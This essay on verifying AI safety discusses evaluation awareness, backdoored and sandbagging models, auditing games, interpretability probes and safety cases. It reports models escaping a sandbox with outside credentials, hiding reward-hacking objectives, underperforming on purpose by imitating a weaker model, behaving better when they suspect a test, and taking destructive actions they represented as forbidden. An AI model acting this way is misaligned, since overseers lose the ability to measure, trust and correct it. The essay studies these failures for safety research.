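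Claims about safety are harder to support than claims about ability because they are claims that something is absent, which no number of harmless answers can prove.

Evaluators also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This assumption may fail if the model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. The model may notice an invented company name or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave, and then act more carefully than it otherwise would. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

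Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for programs that might do damage outside it. In most scenarios, the model could solve the task only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, the newest version, in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than earlier models did. It may have become safer, or it may hold back mainly when it thinks it is being tested, and these scores can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

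### What a search can show about absence

Barez and colleagues argue that verifying the absence of a capability requires mechanistic methods because behavioural tests can confirm only its presence. This makes sense in principle. If researchers had a complete account of how a network computes its answers, they could check whether any part of it carried out a dangerous computation. The proofs about small transformers that find the largest number in a list come close to this.

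However, Barez and colleagues also accept that analyses of large models are incomplete. In their hypothetical example, researchers analyse 30 per cent of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, but the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. If a search never raises false alarms, the chance that the circuit exists after the search has found nothing is

remaining chance = *p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

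where *p* is the chance beforehand that the circuit exists, and *m* is the chance that the search would miss it. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, so *m* is 70 per cent. Finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent. A search that missed just 5 per cent of such circuits would lower it to about half a per cent.

Nobody can yet measure what share of a large model's computation an analysis covers, and a search can miss a circuit even in the part it covers. Researchers often choose which features to examine by their descriptions, but a feature with a harmless description may still contribute to deception. A replacement model may lack a mechanism that the original model has. Even careful explanations of tiny networks have needed revision. Barez and colleagues describe work on networks that learned group operations, a mathematical family that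 includes modular addition. Two later teams each found the earlier explanations incomplete.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched. For example, they might report that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model has no such circuit. So mechanistic methods can't currently verify absence in a large model either. Like behavioural tests, they can provide evidence for or against it, and the strength of that evidence depends on *m*. To estimate *m*, researchers have to test the methods on models that they know contain hidden behaviours.

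### Planted behaviours

In 2024, Hubinger and others trained language models to work normally unless the input contained a certain cue, and then to produce deliberately flawed work. Standard safety training didn't remove this backdoor, and training against known failures often taught the models to conceal it better. But Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and others could predict whether the backdoor was active by using linear probes on the models' activations, with an AUC-ROC above 0.99.

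A probe can't show how the backdoor works, but someone who only wants a warning may not need to know, as long as the signal remains reliable. The signal may have been unusually easy to find here, because the researchers had trained the models to switch between two distinct behaviours. A monitor for real use also needs a very low false alarm rate. If it wrongly flags one request in 100, it will raise 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million daily requests.

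In an auditing game, investigators try to find a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and others. The model's objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways its designers didn't intend, and its developers had trained it not to reveal this. Three of four human teams found the objective.

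The result shows that people can uncover a model's concealed objective. But the number of successful teams doesn't show how much evidence from inside the model helped them, and one model is too few to estimate *m* in general. Marks and others also used purely behavioural techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message, which sometimes reveals what its training conversations were like.

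### A game of deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, organised by researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models had the abilities being tested. The other three were benign. The red team also gave some models odd habits that might raise false suspicions, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

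In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, varying their prompts, and probing their activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones. One of the benign models was small, but the red team had padded it with layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

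The sandbagging model they missed, called Cedar, had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model. Its answers contained no suspicious mistakes, and changing the prompt improved its results less than it improved those of some benign models. The blue team's probes, trained to tell whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character, did give Cedar high deception scores on many of the tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that these scores fell when they gave Cedar the password.

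The probes provided better evidence than the models' answers did, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives and repeated answer options also triggered them, and the team had no good way to correct for this, so it couldn't tell which detections were real. On the second sandbagging model, one probe didn't work at all. Its score didn't rise when the team told the model to underperform.

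In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They trained each model on a single correct solution to a task, then tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. Cedar improved so much that they correctly identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on the second sandbagging model's weak task. When the researchers trained that model later, its accuracy on the task rose by 35 percentage points. The blue team finished with two of the five models identified correctly.

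Training could also improve an honest model. The blue team mistook one benign model's 10-point gain on a science benchmark for a sign of sandbagging. Even the second model had been holding back less than its 35-point gain suggested, since the password improved its accuracy by only 13 points. Training was therefore better at removing underperformance than at detecting it.

Evaluators who only want to know how capable a model could be may not need to detect sandbagging. They can train the model on correct examples and use the higher score. If training doesn't raise the score, that is better evidence than an ordinary test gives that the model lacks the ability. This method changes the model's weights but doesn't require understanding its circuits, which counts against the claim that only mechanistic methods can help show that an ability is absent.

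Taylor and colleagues warn that performance may be easier to restore in models with passwords than in models that underperform for other reasons. Training on examples from a different task did not reliably restore performance, and for some dangerous tasks evaluators may not have a correct solution to train on.

### Comparing auditing tools

A human team can play each game only once, because it then knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI investigator, which let them compare tools over many runs. They made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or showing a political bias in certain discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing it.

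The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The three best tools didn't examine the target model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when the target had to continue a piece of raw text. It was 53.2 per cent when the target wrote the user's messages and 51.6 per cent when it was given the first words of its answer.

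The five internal tools included a sparse autoencoder, a language model trained to describe activations, and two kinds of steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity. Steering towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools, in percentage points | Behavioural tools |
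|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 | Up to 86.6% success |
| Documents describing it | The same, with penalties for confessing | −3.5 | Up to 82.6% success |
| Conversations showing it | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 either way | Modest gains |
| Conversations showing it | The same, with penalties for confessing | −3.8 | Gains of 2.1 points at most |

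Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's bias on a policy question in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and the model that describes activations raised it to 14, but two of the behavioural tools reached 15. Another model treated one group of users more favourably, and none of the internal tools helped reveal this. Having that model write users' messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

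Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. In one case, the autoencoder found features closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as investigators become more capable.

None of the tools traced a circuit, so the experiment is a fair test of current auditing tools but not of mechanistic evidence in general. Circuit analysis normally starts from a behaviour that researchers already know about, whereas the hard part of an audit is finding the behaviour.

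The two studies tested different kinds of hidden behaviour, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether internal tools do better than behavioural ones. The political bias shows in a model's answers once someone raises the right subject, so asking more varied questions is a good way to find it. Without the password, nobody could tell Cedar's answers from those of a weaker model. Internal evidence should be most useful for behaviour like Cedar's, where the outputs contain almost no clue.

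These experiments also give a rough estimate of *m*. Averaged over all the tools, the AI investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. If an evaluator initially put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 10 per cent, a failed search would lower it to about 5 per cent for the easiest kind and 8 per cent for the hardest. The real effect could be smaller or larger, because every model in the experiment had something to find, and an investigator with ten guesses would probably also wrongly report hidden behaviours in a normal model.

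### Evaluation awareness inside released models

Developers face a similar problem with the models they release, except that nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during tests that it seemed to be being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* puts the rate at about 13 per cent, much higher than for earlier models. Counting these remarks could miss cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, so Anthropic also examined its activations and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training.

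Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes experiments in which researchers inhibited such representations. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, it should have behaved worse when they suppressed that recognition. They concluded that recognition influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model didn't mention being tested. But in every experiment, the model still behaved about as well as its predecessors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, or better.

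This is mechanistic evidence in the strict sense, and it bears on a question that couldn't be answered from the original test scores. But the features accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model mentioned a test or misbehaved, and Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism behind the effect. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategy to deceive.

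The experiment could also have left some recognition in place, if the model represents it in ways the researchers didn't find. As with other interventions, the result needs to be compared with the effects of equally large changes in other directions. Anthropic recommends that developers make internal audits a standard part of safety testing, but also calls for more realistic tests. It argues that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios wouldn't be enough for confidence about real use.

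Later models recognise tests more often. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been only modest. For Mythos 5.2, the company used an AI investigator with interpretability tools to review test records. A second model then scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked recognition of a test to a particular choice Mythos 5.2 made.

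*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 records reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures are weaker evidence than the Sonnet 4.5 experiment because they rely on a model's judgement that the readings and the choice were connected, rather than on an intervention. In Karvonen's contest, similar tools rarely identified the link between a prompt and a behaviour.

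cheema also objects that the company gives little idea of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 of 1,000 test records, and that recognition of the test influenced it in 430 others. If it would otherwise have misbehaved in those at the same rate as in the remaining 570, its true rate is about 0.9 per cent instead of 0.5. But if it held back in all 430 only because it recognised the test, the true rate is 43.5 per cent. The number of influenced records can't tell an evaluator which of these is closer to the truth. Running the same scenarios again with the recognition suppressed would give some idea.

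### How much the newest assessments rest on internal evidence

Anthropic has gradually used these methods more. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had "experimented with" practical uses of attribution graphs, sparse autoencoders and models that describe activations. In June 2026, it used interpretability to study cases where Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

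The company already knew from the model's behaviour that it had done something destructive, and the internal evidence helps to explain why. If a model deletes files because it mistakes them for temporary ones, developers might give it better information, but that probably won't solve the problem if the model represents the deletion as forbidden and carries on anyway.

The overall risk ratings seem to depend more on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company raised it because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything researchers had found inside a model. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

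The rating for Mythos 5.2 is also low. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic supports it with interpretability research, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and external testing. Anthropic acknowledges that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real behaviour harder to predict, but doesn't treat this as a reason to withhold the model.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that some of the company's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess, so they may share its blind spots.

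Under the formula for *m*, a second search helps more when it doesn't miss the same behaviours as the first. Suppose two searches each miss half of all hidden behaviours, and neither finds anything. If their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter, and a 10 per cent suspicion falls to about 3 per cent. If both miss the same half, the suspicion stays at about 5 per cent, where the first search left it. Internal evidence can therefore be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it fails in different cases. It loses some of this advantage when a related language model interprets the readings.

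It is also hard to tell which findings would have changed a verdict. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by thezvi that tentatively accepts the low misalignment rating, criticises Anthropic for not saying which scores would have triggered its next threshold for biological risk. The same criticism applies to measurements of evaluation awareness, which may inform a company's judgement but don't constrain it unless the company decides beforehand what it would do if the figure were 60 or 80 per cent.

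### Access for auditors

In 2024, Stephen Casper and others argued that outside auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they can only send it prompts and read its answers. With access to its weights and activations, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study its internals and train it further.

The experiments with planted behaviours support this argument, but only partly because of what interpretability achieved. The blue team identified Cedar once they could train it, which an ordinary user can't do. Two of the best behavioural tools in *AuditBench* made the target model write a user's messages or continue raw text, which a normal chat window doesn't allow either. The case for giving auditors this kind of access is therefore stronger than the case for requiring mechanistic evidence, since they could use the access for whichever method works best.

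Auditors also need access to the right version of a model. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a more capable version is a cautious way to look for dangerous abilities, but it is less informative about tendencies such as deception, because later training can change them in either direction.

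Wider knowledge of a model's internals carries risks too. Barez and colleagues point out that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help people write prompts that avoid the mechanism. They also worry that capable models might learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. They consider the first risk a reason to disclose findings carefully, but not to restrict the research, because openness also lets others check the results. A developer can reduce this risk by giving vetted auditors access without publishing every detail.

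### Judging partial tools by their use

Some interpretability researchers no longer aim to explain models completely. Barez and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach, which they associate with a 2025 publication by Neel Nanda and others. Its supporters concentrate on tools that help with safety now, such as monitoring and steering, and test them on measurable tasks that stand in for the real problem. Under this approach, a tool should do its job better than simpler alternatives.

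Hendrycks similarly doesn't think his group's progress on making models safer depends on understanding the circuits involved. In AI Frontiers, he reports that the group has used representation engineering to remove dangerous knowledge from models and make them more honest and harder to attack.

The record so far is mixed by the pragmatic standard. Before the blue team could train Cedar, probes gave the best evidence about it. By suppressing test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, researchers answered a question that the model's scores had left unresolved. In *AuditBench*, however, cheaper behavioural tools did better overall. Mechanistic work can also be expensive, as training one kind of transcoder on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Barez and colleagues warn that spending heavily on such work could delay simpler safeguards.

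A weakness of the pragmatic approach is that a tool can work on the stand-in task but fail in use. Steering that reduces a fault on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and the developer gets no warning when it stops working. Some understanding of the mechanism might help by showing which conditions the tool depends on. Developers can also keep testing the tool on new inputs while it is in use, and combine it with behavioural safeguards that fail in different ways.

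### What rules and safety cases ask for

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must assess and mitigate four systemic risks, including loss of control. The duty to assess this risk doesn't in itself require them to provide mechanistic evidence. But Seth and Sankarapu argue that governance requires conclusions that behavioural tests can't verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives.

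In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, covering eight properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured its intended property, covered the whole of it, and supported conclusions about real use. No study did well on the last of these. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a term that describes the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

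Uuk and colleagues recommend behavioural tests of deception over asking models about themselves, because models may answer such questions from memorised facts. They also want more realistic tests, monitoring after release, and independent evaluators. They don't conclude that regulators should turn to mechanistic evidence, but they accept that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should let a model try to escape human control to find out whether it would succeed. Internal evidence could be especially useful in such cases, though researchers would have the same difficulty checking whether it was right.

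A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all contexts without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Other claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxes, that would limit the damage if the company were wrong.

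None of the eight main claims is about a model's mechanisms. Internal evidence can support some of them, but the argument doesn't require a complete explanation of any model. The limitations Anthropic lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it has found. Better mechanistic evidence could strengthen the case most on these two points.

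If a regulator required only an interpretability analysis, a developer could comply with a narrow search that had little chance of finding anything. A more useful rule would require the developer to report what the search covered, how often the same method had found planted behaviours in comparable models, and how often it had raised false alarms on normal ones. Regulators could require the same information about behavioural tests.
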